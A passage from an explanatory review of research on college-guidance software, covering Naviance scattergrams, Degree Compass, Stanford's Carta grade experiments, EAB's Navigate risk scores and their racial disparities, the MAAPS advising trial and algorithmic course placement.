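The benefit per student is probably larger at the bottom, where moving from a community college to a four-year college can determine whether someone gets a degree at all. At the top, according to the Hechinger Report, research by the economist Raj Chetty found that attending one of a few elite private colleges instead of a leading public university did not raise average income, though it greatly improved the chance of reaching the top 1 per cent of earners.

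High achievers from poor families have more to lose if a chart deters them from applying to highly selective colleges. Tomkins and colleagues point out that these colleges often cost low-income students less than other colleges because they give generous financial aid. A deterred student could end up at a college that is less selective and more expensive. The main results adjust for income and race but do not show whether disadvantaged high achievers were deterred more than others.

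### Changing the chart

The harm seems to come partly from the average lines and partly from the missing colleges, so a redesign might remove it and still show ordinary students that a four-year college is within reach. Dropping the lines has the strongest support, because Mulhern isolated their effect. Tomkins and colleagues suggest shading the region in which an applicant is competitive. A wide region would be better than an average, but students just below its lower edge might give up in the same way.

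Tomkins and colleagues also propose adding regional or national data, so that colleges that no one from the school has applied to would still appear. Cialfo, a rival product, already lets a school with little data of its own draw on results from other Cialfo schools, according to *Set your scattergram default settings*. Outside data would help small schools most, though students may care less about strangers' results than their schoolmates'. A lower minimum would also reveal more colleges but would somewhat reduce privacy. Cialfo's minimum is three, according to its *Scattergrams*.

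Their remaining proposal is to present the student's list as a whole, with a mix of safe, well-matched and ambitious colleges. Scoir's *More touchpoints for Predictive Chances* describes another rival that sorts suggested colleges into Reach, Level and Likely and shows estimated admission chances above the scattergrams. In the trial by Larroucau and colleagues, alerts encouraged applicants who were almost certain to get into their first choice to aim higher, which gives some reason for optimism. But a forecast based on grades and scores will be least reliable at the most selective American colleges, where the deterrence occurs.

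Naviance has changed since the study period, with PowerSchool announcing side-by-side college comparisons and real-time admissions data in 2025. The next summer, PowerSchool (2026) listed improvements including AI-powered guidance and a better course planner, but no change to the scattergram. The 2023 study appears to be the latest large evaluation of scattergrams, and its data end with the 2019–20 cycle, when most highly ranked universities still required a test score. A company could test a new design cheaply by giving half its schools a chart without the lines and comparing where students in the two groups of schools apply and enrol.

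## Do course-planning tools change what undergraduates study and how well they do?

American undergraduates choose a major and most of their courses, often knowing little about a course before it starts. Several universities have built planners to help them choose. In the larger randomised experiments, giving students more information made almost no difference to what they chose to study, but one planner lowered students' grades.

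### Degree Compass

In 2011, Austin Peay State University in Tennessee introduced Degree Compass, a course recommender designed by Tristan Denley, a mathematician who was then the university's provost. Denley writes in *Degree Compass Course Recommendation System* that more than half of the university's students received Pell grants, the federal aid for low-income students, and that many were unfamiliar with how degree programmes work.

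The software ranked courses in three steps, which Denley (2012), in *Austin Peay State University*, describes:

1. It found the courses that counted towards the student's degree.
2. It put first those that came next in the usual sequence and were most central to the university's curriculum.
3. It adjusted the order using the grade it expected the student to get in each course, based on her transcript and hundreds of thousands of past grades.

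Students saw each course rated from one to five stars. Five stars meant that the course suited the student's stage of the degree and that she would probably do as well in it as in any other that met her requirements, not that she would get an A. Only advisers saw the predicted grades. According to *This Mathematician Brought Big Data to Advising. Then Deeper Questions Emerged* (Wexler, 2017), Denley also left out all demographic data in the hope of removing bias.

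Denley wrote that the predictions were within 0.56 of a letter grade on average, and that students' grades were 0.46 of a letter higher in recommended courses than in others. In 2012 Bill Gates, whose foundation helped pay for the project, told an audience that students did half a letter grade better in the suggested classes, according to the Nashville radio station WPLN.

That comparison is close to circular. Suppose a student usually gets Bs in psychology and Cs in chemistry, and both subjects count towards her degree. Software with this information will recommend psychology. If she takes both, her grade in the recommended course will be a full letter higher, whether or not she ever saw the stars. The gap of 0.46 shows that the software was fairly good at predicting grades, but not that anyone did better by following its advice.

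Denley's figures on racial gaps have a similar weakness. Among students attempting 12 credit hours in a term, White students earned 10.06 on average and Black students 8.06. Among those who took only recommended courses, the averages were 11 and 10.3, a gap of 0.7 credits instead of 2. The software may have caused part of this difference. But the students in the second comparison were taking courses they were likely to pass anyway, and because nobody can earn more than 12 credits, gaps are small in any group that passes nearly everything.

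Wexler reports that the university's six-year graduation rate rose from 33 to 37.4 per cent after the launch, with larger gains for low-income students (25 to 31 per cent) and Black students (28.7 to 33.8 per cent). There was no control group. Because Denley had already published the same figures in 2014, the students behind the higher rate must have enrolled by 2008. They were at least in their third year when the tool appeared, so it could have affected only the later part of their studies. Denley was also working on other ways to raise completion, including redesigned teaching, and these could have contributed.

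Austin Peay also had a financial interest in the software, which the Canadian company Desire2Learn licensed. The university was to receive 20 per cent of the royalties, according to WPLN. A $1 million grant paid to introduce the software at three more Tennessee campuses. This would have been a good opportunity for a randomised trial, but none of the figures above comes from one.

Critics worried more about what the software would encourage than about the statistics. One junior professor feared it would push weaker students towards less challenging classes, according to KQED MindShift's *Netflix-Style Recommendations for College Classes*. Denley replied that the tool suggested only courses the degree already allowed, and that "academic curiosity is a luxury that lots of people simply cannot afford". He had a point, since a student whose scholarship runs out after a year of unneeded courses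 may never graduate. Finding out whether the software moved weaker students into easier courses requires a control group.

### A randomised test at Stanford

Stanford's Carta shows students the past grades and workloads of each course but does not rank courses for them. The researchers who built it ran two experiments on it and reported them in *How a data-driven course planning tool affects college students' GPA* (Chaturapruek, Dee and colleagues, 2018).

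The first experiment used the official launch in August 2016, when most students had not heard of Carta. The researchers randomly chose about half of 6,516 undergraduates to receive an email from the registrar and a link in their online to-do list. The rest received neither but could still use the site. By December, 80 per cent of the encouraged students and 52 per cent of the others had used it.

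The encouraged students' GPAs that autumn were 0.05 standard deviations lower, after adjustment for class year, major and earlier grades. A gap that large would turn up about one time in 200 if the encouragement had no effect. Without the adjustment, the gap was 0.03 standard deviations and borderline statistically significant. Encouragement had no detectable effect on how many courses students dropped.

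The headline figure is larger because it is the effect on students who used Carta as a result of the encouragement. Chaturapruek and colleagues estimate that using Carta lowered these students' GPA by 0.28 standard deviations. That is 0.16 grade points, or about half the distance from a B+ to a B, according to Stanford News' *Knowing previous students' grades affects undergraduates' GPA, Stanford scholars find*.

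The evidence that grades fell is much stronger than the evidence of how far they fell, and the true effect may be smaller than the paper's estimate. Dividing the 0.05 fall by the 28-point difference in usage gives about 0.18, and the paper does not explain why its estimate is so much higher. Encouraged students, including many who would have found Carta anyway, also started using it earlier. If the earlier start lowered their grades too, attributing the whole fall to the extra users overstates the effect on each of them.

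The fall was larger among students who probably had the most to learn from the data. It was 0.47 standard deviations among first- and second-year students and a statistically insignificant 0.16 among older students. Among students past their first year, it was 0.35 for those with below-median grades and 0.07 for those with better grades. A tool meant to spread information more evenly may therefore have hurt weaker students more. But the differences between these groups are small enough to be due to chance, and the estimate for first-years is especially uncertain because 84 per cent of first-years in the control group used Carta without encouragement.

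The researchers did not break the results down by race, gender or social class. They call that an essential next step.

### Which information lowered grades

The second experiment, in autumn 2017, covered 5,989 students who logged in to Carta. Each course page had one card showing past students' grades and another showing the weekly hours they reported. The researchers randomly assigned students to see both cards open, only one open, or both closed. Anyone could open a closed card with a click, and students with both cards closed opened 47 per cent of the grade cards, so the experiment compares easy access with slightly harder access.

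Averaged over the whole design, an open grade card lowered GPA by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.02). An open hours card raised it by 0.03 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The results seem more complicated when the four groups are considered separately.

| Cards open by default | GPA compared with both closed (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Grades only | −0.01 |
| Hours only | +0.06 |
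| Both | −0.02 |

Grade information had almost no effect by itself, but it seems to have cancelled the benefit of knowing the hours. The paper is inconsistent about how strong the evidence for this interaction is. The text gives a p-value of 0.003, while the regression table puts it between 0.05 and 0.10. Students with both cards open, the condition closest to the full planner, did not do significantly worse than those with both closed, so the second experiment does not reproduce a fall as large as the first.

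If a university published workloads but hid grades, students with well-connected friends would still find out which courses have generous grading, while students without such friends would have to guess. Chaturapruek and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and it is a good reason not to base the decision on a lower average GPA alone.

### Why effort, and not easier or harder courses

There was no evidence in either experiment that the lower grades came from Carta giving students the confidence to take harder courses. The groups did not differ detectably on any of eight measures of their autumn courses. Five concerned difficulty: the share of A grades the courses usually gave, the weekly hours, the number of units, the course level and the seniority of the students who normally took them. The other three concerned variety, such as how many departments a student's courses came from.

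These eight averages would miss some changes, such as a student swapping an economics course for a psychology course of the same difficulty. But it is hard to see how such swaps would lower grades, and if the mix of courses did not get harder, students must have earned lower grades in courses that were no harder.

To check, the researchers compared the grades of encouraged students with those of other students in the same course. The encouraged students got lower grades in 16 of the 20 courses most popular with first-years, which would be unlikely if encouragement had no effect, but in only 8 of the next 20. Among second-years, the encouraged students did worse in 13 of the top 20 courses and 14 of the next 20.

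Mitchell Stevens, one of the researchers, gave Stanford News a plausible explanation. New students do not know how hard their courses will be, so when they see that most people in a course got an A, they relax and work a little less. The hours card fits this explanation, because students who know that a course takes 15 hours a week can plan for them. However, nobody measured effort, and Stevens presented the idea as an interpretation. The lower grades may not even leave students worse off. A student at a high-pressure university might gladly give up a sixth of a grade point for more sleep, and the experiments recorded grades but not sleep, stress or learning.

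At Cornell University, publishing median course grades online from 1998 led students, especially weaker ones, to move towards leniently graded courses, according to research that Chaturapruek and colleagues cite. Another study they cite found, like theirs, that grades affected effort but not course selection. If most Stanford courses give mostly As, a grade chart offers little reason to prefer one course to another, which might explain the difference from Cornell. In that case, the Stanford result may not carry over to a university like Austin Peay, where failing is a real possibility.

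### Showing workloads and predicted grades

Other researchers have tried showing students forecasts about a course or about themselves. Borchers and Pardos (2025), in *Course Load Analytics Interventions on Higher Education Course Selection*, noted that credit hours, the official measure of workload, count only time. They used models built on enrolment and online-classroom records to predict how much time, mental effort and psychological stress each course involves.

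They then asked 61 undergraduates at a large public university to choose between pairs of courses that met the same requirement. A randomly chosen group saw the three predictions beside the usual catalogue entry, and the rest saw only the catalogue entry. Students who saw the predictions tended to choose the lighter course, and mental effort influenced their choices most, followed by stress. Credit hours had no detectable influence on the choices of students who saw only the catalogue entry.

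Students tended to choose the course with the fewest predicted hours of work per credit, not simply the one with the least work overall. By this measure, a four-credit course predicted to take ten hours a week (2.5 hours per credit) is better than a three-credit course predicted to take nine (3 hours per credit). This is sensible for a student with a job, although a university might not be happy to see its students choosing courses this way.

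The students' choices were hypothetical. They compared two courses that satisfied the same requirement, so few factors other than workload could influence their choice. In a real enrolment week, students also care about the timetable, the lecturer and where their friends are going, and Stanford's hours card did not detectably change which courses students took. Borchers and Pardos found the same effect among first-year and more senior students, but that comparison does not show whether the effect varies by income, race or gender, and a sample of 61 people was probably too small to show this.

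In a 2021 qualitative study, researchers gave students an interactive display of their own predicted grades and found that students could become so intent on maximising their results that they neglected things like workload. In a follow-up experiment, students seemed to put more effort into choosing courses when the predictions were more specific. Both findings are about how students plan, not which courses they later take or how well they do in them.

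Denley's decision to keep predicted grades from students therefore has some merit. Iris Palmer, a policy analyst interviewed by Wexler, said that students arguably have a right to their own data, but that a discouraging prediction can put them off. The Stanford experiments point to the opposite risk, that an encouraging prediction makes students complacent.

### Recommendations meant to widen interests

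A recommender that suggests courses similar students took tends to narrow what a student sees. A simple remedy tested in AskOski, the course recommender at the University of California, Berkeley, is to allow only one suggestion per department. Students then see courses from fields they know nothing about, described in unfamiliar terms, and may dismiss them for that reason.

*Skill-based Explanations for Serendipitous Course Recommendation* tested whether explaining a course recommendation helps. The researchers used software to extract skills from course descriptions, then suggested five courses to each of 53 Berkeley undergraduates. For each suggested course, a random 28 of the students also saw up to seven skills they had already met in earlier courses and up to seven that would be new.

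The explanations made no difference to how interested students were. On a scale from 1 to 5, average interest was 2.78 with explanations and 2.80 without, both slightly below neutral. The more a course surprised students, the less they wanted to take it. The paper's abstract says that explanations increased interest, particularly in highly unexpected courses, but the increase for those courses was 0.22 points and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30).

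The more promising result concerns students who had not yet declared a major. Those who saw explanations gave "neutral" answers 16 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for those who did not. The researchers take this as a sign of greater confidence, which would be useful, since undecided students have the most to gain from exploring. But only 15 participants were undeclared, nine who saw explanations and six who did not. Fewer neutral answers could also mean more negative ones.

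All of these results are based on students' stated interest. The researchers point out that students may say they like a course and never enrol, and suggest tracking enrolment. They compared students who had declared a major with those who had not, but compared no other groups. It is still unknown whether a recommender can persuade students to take courses outside their usual subjects, and whether they are glad afterwards.

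### Telling students where majors lead

Choosing a major matters more than choosing any one course, and universities have reasons to hurry students along. Tennessee's Board of Regents followed 4,470 students for three years, as Wexler reports. Of those who settled on a programme in their first year, 95 per cent were still there at the end, compared with 29 per cent of those who remained undecided. (Again this is not evidence that choosing early keeps students enrolled, since a student who is thinking of leaving has little reason to pick a major.)

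Planning tools often show the earnings or jobs of a major's graduates to help students choose better. *Major Disappointment* (Carrell, Lusher and Rury, 2020), the largest test of this idea, covered more than 13,000 undergraduates at the University of California, Davis. Some students received an email listing popular majors and, depending on their group, each major's average salary, the share of its graduates who were very satisfied with their jobs, or the share whose work was closely related to their degree. The other students received either a short message about the importance of choosing a major or no email. The first round, in autumn 2017, included a random sample of all students, and the second, in spring 2018, included only students who had not declared a major.

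The researchers then looked up which majors students actually took. There was room for an effect, since 46 per cent of first-years changed or added a major before leaving. The emails did not detectably change these choices. First-years who received the salary email changed major 2.6 percentage points more often than the others, a difference well within the range of chance, and they were no more likely to move to a better-paid field.

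The null result is much more precise for undeclared students than for first-years. With about 1,700 first-years in the sample, the study cannot rule out that the salary email raised their rate of switching by as much as 10 points. Undeclared students who received the email chose majors paying an average of $777 a year less than the control group's, and the margin of error rules out an increase of more than about $630, or 1 per cent of the typical salary.

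Carrell and colleagues split the results by class year and gender. Women who received the satisfaction email switched majors 3.5 points more often, but this did not hold among women in their first two years, who had the most time to switch. The researchers think the result is probably due to chance. They had data on race and on whether students' parents had gone to college, but did not report separate results by either. About 40 per cent of the students were first-generation, so an effect confined to that group could have mattered.

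Earlier studies had found that such facts change students' stated preferences. Ruder and Van Noy (2017), in *Labor Market Expectations and Major Choice for Low-Income, First-Generation College Students*, found in a survey experiment that information about graduates' pay lowered what students expected to earn, mostly in majors other than their own. There were some signs that the effect varied by family background. The information did not change students' choice of major, according to *Study* (2018), a Campus Technology news report on the research.

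Carrell and colleagues suggest three reasons why their result is more discouraging than earlier ones. Students surveyed just after reading that engineers earn more may feel they are supposed to say they prefer engineering. People who volunteer for experiments may be unusually responsive. An email may also be too little, since an earlier field experiment that did shift majors used a much more intensive approach.

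The third explanation leaves some hope for better tools, but not for a planner that only adds salaries to its list of majors, which is about as small an intervention as the Davis emails. The information that changed choices in Chile and New Haven told parents about their own applications while they could still act on it. A planner could do something similar by telling a student, for example, that the course she is about to skip is required for her intended major. Even a display that doesn't change students' choices can affect their grades, as Carta's did, so a university that adds one should check grades as well as enrolments.

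## Do risk scores push students out of demanding majors?

Planners such as Carta give information to students, but a risk score usually goes to an adviser, who may have it open during a meeting with the student. Unlike some other software, the score does not place students in courses. Critics fear that an adviser who sees "high risk" beside a chemistry major will suggest something easier, most often to Black students. Researchers have good evidence on how the scores differ by race and how often such predictions are wrong, but very little on whether the scores lead students to change majors.

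### How a major affects the score

The best-documented product is Navigate, sold by EAB. EAB's *Student Success Predictive Model Report* (2020), written for the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, describes the university's model. The model used the records of students who started between 2006 and 2018 to give each current student a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that she would still be enrolled or have graduated the following term.

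One input to the risk score is the average outcome of all students in the same major. In EAB's example, if 90 per cent of chemistry students graduate, every chemistry student gets a 90 on this measure. It was among the most influential inputs on a student's first day, during her first 60 credits and again after 120 credits.

A change of major can raise a student's score when nothing else about her has changed. In an invented example, a biology student scores 0.70, so the odds that she stays are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Sociology's average is 15 points higher than biology's, and the model raises the odds by 4 per cent for each point. If she switches, her odds rise to 2.33 × 1.04¹⁵, or 4.2, and her score rises to 0.81. Her apparent risk of leaving falls from 30 to 19 per cent. But sociology's average may be higher because of who chooses sociology, in which case switching would not change her actual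 risk.

Navigate had a function called Major Explorer that showed advisers how a student's risk might fall in a different major, according to The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops “Race” from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation*. But in its report to Milwaukee, EAB warned that the inputs were not necessarily causes and recommended against acting on individual inputs without other evidence.

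Advisers also saw only some of the inputs. EAB's 2018 guide lists eight factors that could appear on a student's profile. EAB's data scientists chose them partly because advisers could act on them. The list includes the student's rank within her major and the major's average outcome, but not race. In Milwaukee's model, race was among the strongest predictors before enrolment and on the first day. If Milwaukee's advisers saw the standard list, a new student's score could have been low partly because of her race while the screen drew attention to her major.

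EAB has since changed the label. In *Using Navigate Analytics to Inform Data-Driven Planning* (2022), an EAB webinar for universities, the software converts scores into a low, medium or high "Predicted Support Level". The presenters described two biology majors who both had a 2.5 GPA and 30 credits after their first year. One eventually graduated and the other left. EAB argues that prediction can distinguish between such students when grades cannot.

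By EAB's figures for Milwaukee, if advisers contacted the quarter of students with the lowest scores, they would reach 47 per cent of those about to leave, compared with 35 per cent if they chose the quarter with the lowest GPAs and 25 per cent if they chose a quarter at random. The model is therefore better than grades alone at identifying students who will leave, but contacting this group would still miss more than half of them.

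### The Markup's investigation

In March 2021 The Markup's Todd Feathers published an investigation of Navigate, software that more than 500 universities were using. It drew on documents about the models and on risk data, grouped by race, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, the University of Houston, Texas A&M and Milwaukee. The software rated Black students high risk at two to four times the rate of White students. Nearly all the universities The Markup examined used race as a predictor, and at several it was among the most influential predictors. Criminal-justice risk tools have not used race as an input since the 1960s, according to The Markup's *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021).

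Feathers also reported that few faculty members and advisers had learned how the software calculated the scores or how to interpret them, and that some administrators, including at Texas A&M, did not know that race was an input. Faculty members told Feathers that the software encouraged them to steer high-risk students into "easier" majors, particularly away from mathematics and science. Ruha Benjamin, a professor of African American studies at Princeton, said that advisers already discouraged Black, Latino and Indigenous students from certain majors and now had "complex" maths to back them up.

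EAB replied that each university decides which variables to use. Ed Venit, an EAB executive, said the option to include race was meant to draw attention to disparities and push universities to act on them. EAB also said it was reviewing the use of demographic data with its clients.

Texas A&M announced that it would remove the scores from advisers' dashboards and asked EAB for new models without race. Houston made no changes, and at Amherst a statistics professor found that the option to view scores had disappeared for some users, though another professor could still see them.

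The investigation documented scores and practices but did not measure changes of major, so it cannot show that any student left chemistry because of a score, or that Black students did so more often. The faculty members' accounts are evidence that the software put pressure on advisers, but they do not show how often advisers gave in or how students responded.

The racial gap in high-risk labels also does not prove that the scores were wrong, because cutoffs exaggerate differences between groups. Suppose that the scores of Black and White students have the same bell-shaped spread, but Black students' average risk is half a standard deviation higher. A cutoff that labels 10 per cent of White students high risk will label 22 per cent of Black students high risk. If the averages are a full standard deviation apart, it will label 39 per cent. Testing the scores for bias would require knowing whether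 Black and White students with the same score left equally often, which cannot be determined from The Markup's grouped data.

### Taking race out of the model

Universities and vendors still differ on whether to use race. Georgia State's alerts do not use it. The University of Montana's *Predictive Analytics*, a guide for advisers who use Navigate, lists demographic information among the inputs. Civitas Learning's *Navigating Bias in Predictive Modeling* (2023), a white paper from one of EAB's rivals, calls it poor practice to rely on a group label. If students in some group succeed 10 per cent less often, a poor model will lower the score of every member of the group instead of identifying the behaviour behind the difference. EAB now gives each university a report listing the variables every time it updates the model, so administrators should know what they are.

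Removing race from the models probably changes less than critics of its use hope because, as the policy analyst Iris Palmer told The Markup, other facts about a student can stand in for it. Using data from Virginia's community colleges, Bird and colleagues (2021) found that leaving out demographic variables changed their models' accuracy by less than 1 per cent. They concluded that leaving them out would not remove the risk that an "at risk" label would make Black students doubt themselves. A study at a large research university, cited by Gándara and colleagues, also found that racial gaps in predictions largely persisted whether or not the model included race.

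The remaining safeguard is the adviser. EAB maintains that its use of AI in Navigate360 is not automated decision-making under current privacy laws. In practice, much then depends on how well a university trains the people who see the scores. Montana's guide tells advisers not to deter students from a path because of the data alone, and to assume that many students on any flagged list do not need the help on offer. This advice is sensible, but the guide does not show whether advisers follow it.

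### When the predictions are wrong

Gándara and colleagues give the clearest picture of which students such models misjudge. They tested four common types of model, all about 77 per cent accurate, and averaged the results over 30 random splits of the data. The models were too pessimistic about Black and Hispanic students and too optimistic about White and Asian students. Most earlier studies also found that models more often failed to predict the success of minority students.

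One possible cause is that college entrance exams predict performance better for White and Asian students. Another is that the data leave out factors that may matter especially to minority students, such as family support and campus atmosphere.

Part of the gap could also come from turning a probability into a yes-or-no prediction. For example, a model's scores could be exactly right, so that 80 per cent of students who score 0.8 graduate, as do 40 per cent of those who score 0.4. The software might then predict success only for students who score above 0.5.

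| Invented group of 100 | Score 0.8 | Score 0.4 | Graduates | Graduates wrongly predicted to fail | Non-graduates wrongly predicted to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 20 | 72 | 8 (11%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Group B | 50 | 50 | 60 | 20 (33%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

The pattern resembles the one Gándara and colleagues found, although the model treats everyone with the same score identically and its scores are accurate. The error arises when the software turns a 0.4 probability of graduating into "will fail". An adviser who sees only a category such as "high risk", and not the score, cannot tell that four in ten such students graduate.

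Gándara and colleagues tested four standard methods for reducing such gaps. Giving successful students from disadvantaged groups more weight in the training data made almost no difference. Altering other variables, such as family composition, so that they no longer revealed a student's race helped Black students most, but only partly closed the gaps. Building a fairness rule into the training worked best. Training a second model to correct the first made the errors more equal but did not close the gap in how often the model predicted success.

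None of the four eliminated the disparities. According to Gándara and Anahideh, methods applied during training cut the share of Hispanic graduates wrongly predicted to fail from 21 to about 2 per cent. But a model can achieve that by predicting success for almost every Hispanic student, and it would then overlook most of those who need help. Their models predicted whether students would earn any degree within eight years of finishing high school, so the results do not show how accurate a forecast for a particular major would be.

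A student's predicted risk also depends on which method the college chooses. Bird and colleagues compared two common methods, a linear regression and a machine-learning algorithm called XGBoost. Of the students whom the regression rated at high risk of dropping out, XGBoost gave only 60 per cent the same rating.

### Two uses of the same score

These errors can help or harm a student, depending on what the adviser does next. The table applies the error rates found by Gándara and colleagues to 1,000 students from each group and rounds the results to the nearest five. "Flagged" means the model predicted that the student would not earn a degree.

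| Per 1,000 students | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, but graduated | 85 | 105 | 135 |
| Flagged, and did not graduate | 100 | 295 | 265 |
| Not flagged, and did not graduate | 185 | 145 | 105 |

Suppose first that every flagged student gets a tutor. Among students who would otherwise not finish, the tutors reach about two-thirds of the Black students but only about a third of the White students. Of the 400 Black students who get a tutor, 105 would have graduated anyway. The 185 White students whom the model missed lose the most.

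Now suppose the adviser suggests an easier major to every flagged student. In this case, the students who lose out are the 105 Black, 135 Hispanic and 85 White students who were flagged but would have graduated.

Discouragement can also hurt students when the model's prediction is correct. A correct forecast that a student will fail chemistry doesn't mean she would do better in sociology. It reflects how similar students fared with the support the university gave them at the time, and she might have passed with a tutor. EAB gives a similar example, in which a model shows that students with financial need are less likely to succeed in science majors. A university can respond by recruiting fewer of them or by giving them more support, and EAB clearly favours support.

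Universities have a financial reason to accept risk scores that discourage students from staying in demanding majors. EAB has marketed its software as a way to keep students enrolled and avoid the cost of replacing those who leave. Public universities were short of money when such tools spread; Feathers reports that 41 states gave them less in 2018 than in 2008. A student who switches out of engineering and graduates in another subject counts as a success in the retention figures, although nobody learns whether she could have become an engineer.

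Offering students help also carries a risk, though a smaller one. Montana's guide warns of stereotype threat, the worry that one will confirm a negative belief about one's group, which can lower performance. A student who learns that software has marked her as needing support may take it as a judgement of her ability.

### A trial of advising with alerts

The strongest test of advising built on this kind of data is a randomised trial called Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS). Eleven large public universities, led by Georgia State, started the programme in autumn 2016. All the students were from low-income families or the first in their family to attend college. Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment* reports the results after six years.

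Students in the treatment group kept the usual advising and also got a dedicated adviser. Most of these advisers began with no more than 150 students. They helped students plan their degrees, received alerts when students went off course, and contacted them without waiting to be asked. The control group got only the usual advising. Because the trial tested advising with alerts rather than risk scores alone, its results would not have shown how much the software contributed even if the program had worked everywhere.

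The treatment did not work everywhere. Among the 10,037 students in the analysis, 70 per cent of both the treatment and control groups had graduated after six years. Given the size of the study, an average gain of more than about 2 percentage points is unlikely. Persistence, the share of students who had graduated or were still enrolled at least half-time, was 76 per cent in the treatment group and 77 per cent in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

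The evaluation is solid. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that helped pay for it, judged it well conducted, noting that only 4 per cent of students had dropped out of the analysis. The foundation also required the researchers to register their analysis plan publicly, but they did so only after the two-year results were out.

The universities had trouble delivering the programme. At a few, advisers had no working alert system for the first half of the trial. Elsewhere, the alerts were not sent automatically, so advisers had to search for them. At eight universities, students also kept their existing adviser, and some were confused about the new adviser's role. Six universities had lost staff by the end of the second year. Every university except Georgia State stopped the programme after three years, and the pandemic disrupted the fourth year and later ones. The trial is therefore weak evidence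 of what alerts could do under good conditions, but it is a good guide to what a large university is likely to get from adding such a programme to its existing system.

### Why did Georgia State do better?

At Georgia State, 68 per cent of the treatment group graduated, compared with 61 per cent of the control group. Almost all of that gain was among Black students.

| Georgia State students | Graduated, control | Graduated, treatment | Difference |
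|---|---|---|---|
| All (964) | 61% | 68% | +7 points |
| Black (418) | 55% | 70% | +15 points |
| Not Black (520) | 68% | 69% | +1 point |

In the control group, Black students' graduation rate was 13 percentage points lower than other students', but there was no gap in the treatment group. Few interventions have closed a gap that large, so it matters whether the result is real and what caused it.

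Chance could explain some of it. The researchers tested two outcomes at each of 11 universities and counted a result as significant if it would arise less than one time in ten with no effect. If the programme had no effect anywhere, about two of the 22 tests would still pass by luck, and at least one university would show a graduation result as strong as Georgia State's about one time in five. Two tests did pass, for graduation at Georgia State and persistence at the University of California, Riverside.

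Still, Georgia State was the most likely of the 11 universities to show a gain, because it had designed the programme and run it the longest. The result for Black students is also stronger, since a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in 500. The researchers looked closely at Black students because their four-year results had been promising, but the six-year result covers the same students, so it does not independently confirm the earlier one.

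At Riverside, 80 per cent of the treatment group persisted, against 85 per cent of the control group. Graduation rates were almost the same, at 77 and 78 per cent. The gap in persistence came mainly from students still enrolled without a degree in the sixth year, 20 in the treatment group and 38 in the control group. That is a difference of only 18 students, and chance is the simplest explanation.

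Ithaka S+R reports that the effects at Georgia State and Riverside differed significantly from those at the other universities, but the margins of error it gives for these comparisons are implausibly small. Georgia State's margin for the comparison is only about a third of the margin for its own effect, and a comparison can't be more precise than either of the estimates being compared. With a realistic margin, Georgia State's effect still differs fairly clearly from the others, but Riverside's does not.

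Another possible explanation is that Black students received more advising. Those in Georgia State's treatment group averaged 23.3 interactions with their advisers over four years, compared with 21.2 for the others. They were also more likely to have their degree plan reviewed every year (57 per cent against 47). Ithaka S+R suggests these differences may partly explain their gains. But about two extra interactions in four years seem too few to turn a gain of 1 point into one of 15. Georgia State's advisers also met their students no more often than advisers at other universities did.

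It may matter more that Black students had more room to improve, since only 55 per cent of them graduated without the programme. But that can't be the whole explanation either, because across all 11 universities the graduation rate of Black students was only 3 percentage points higher in the treatment group than in the control group, a difference that could be chance. About a third of these students were at Georgia State, where the gain was 15 points, so Black students at the other ten universities must have gained nothing on average.

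The remaining explanation is something particular to Georgia State. One possible reason is that it ran the programme for longer than the others. Ithaka S+R mostly reports that advising there lasted until the sixth year, but in one place says it ended in spring 2020, the fourth year. Georgia State also had better alerts, central advising and years of practice at contacting students early. It was one of only two universities where the MAAPS adviser was the student's sole adviser, though the other saw no significant gain. Because only one university succeeded, there is no way to tell which of these advantages mattered.

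### Did the advising move students out of science?

Ithaka S+R examined whether alerts at Georgia State steered Black students away from science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and found no evidence that they did. In spring 2020, 16 per cent of the Black students in the trial were majoring in these subjects, the same share as among other students. The two shares were also equal within the treatment group.

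The finding is reassuring but does not settle the question. If a larger share of Black students had arrived intending to study science, equal shares four years later would mean that more of them had left science. Comparing Black students in the treatment group with those in the control group would be more informative, because random assignment made the two groups alike at the start. The researchers had both groups' majors but did not report that comparison.

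Even that would show only the effect of more intensive advising, because Georgia State's control group also got advice based on alerts. Georgia State's alerts also respond to what a student has done, such as going off her degree plan, whereas a Navigate score could be low on her first day, before she had taken any classes.

Texas A&M may have created a better test when it removed the scores from advisers' screens while Houston kept them. If the scores were pushing students out of science, the number leaving science majors should have fallen at Texas A&M relative to Houston, with the largest change among Black students. A comparison of two universities during a pandemic would not be a clean experiment, but both universities already have the records needed to run it.

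## Does placing students in courses by algorithm narrow gaps?

Students and advisers can ignore a recommendation, but course placement decides which course a student may start in. Placement is still relevant to recommendations because it shows how different groups are affected when a prediction replaces the usual basis for placement, such as a test or a teacher's judgment. Seven community colleges in New York State and a school district in North Carolina have made that change. In both cases, more students got into the harder course and some gaps in access narrowed, but there is little sign that gaps in course completion did.

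### The test and its replacement

American community colleges admit almost anyone who has finished high school, and most give new students a placement test in maths and English. Students who score too low start in remedial courses, which cost tuition but earn no credit towards a degree. In 2011–12, 68 per cent of students at two-year colleges had taken a remedial course.

Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez (2024), in *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students*, tried to improve on ACCUPLACER, the most widely used of these tests. Among earlier students who went straight into college-level courses, the scores explained roughly 10 per cent of the variation in who passed maths and less than 1 per cent in English. High-school grades typically explained another 10 per cent in each subject.

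The researchers wrote a separate formula for each college and subject. Each formula estimated a student's chance of getting at least a C in the first college-level course, usually from test scores, high-school grades, years since leaving school and type of diploma. The formulas left out race, gender and income. The researchers used ordinary linear regression because the colleges' testing software could not run anything more complicated. When high-school grades were missing, as they were for 37 per cent of students, the formulas used a stand-in value.

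### Who sets the cut-off

A formula that gives a student a 50 per cent chance of passing does not say whether that is good enough. The researchers left that decision to each department and gave it a spreadsheet of the likely consequences. Their illustration for English looks like this:

| Rule for entering college-level English | Students placed | Of those, expected to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Existing test | 40% | 60% |
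| At least a 45% chance of passing | 75% | 60% |
| At least a 55% chance | 60% | 65% |
| At least a 65% chance | 20% | 70% |

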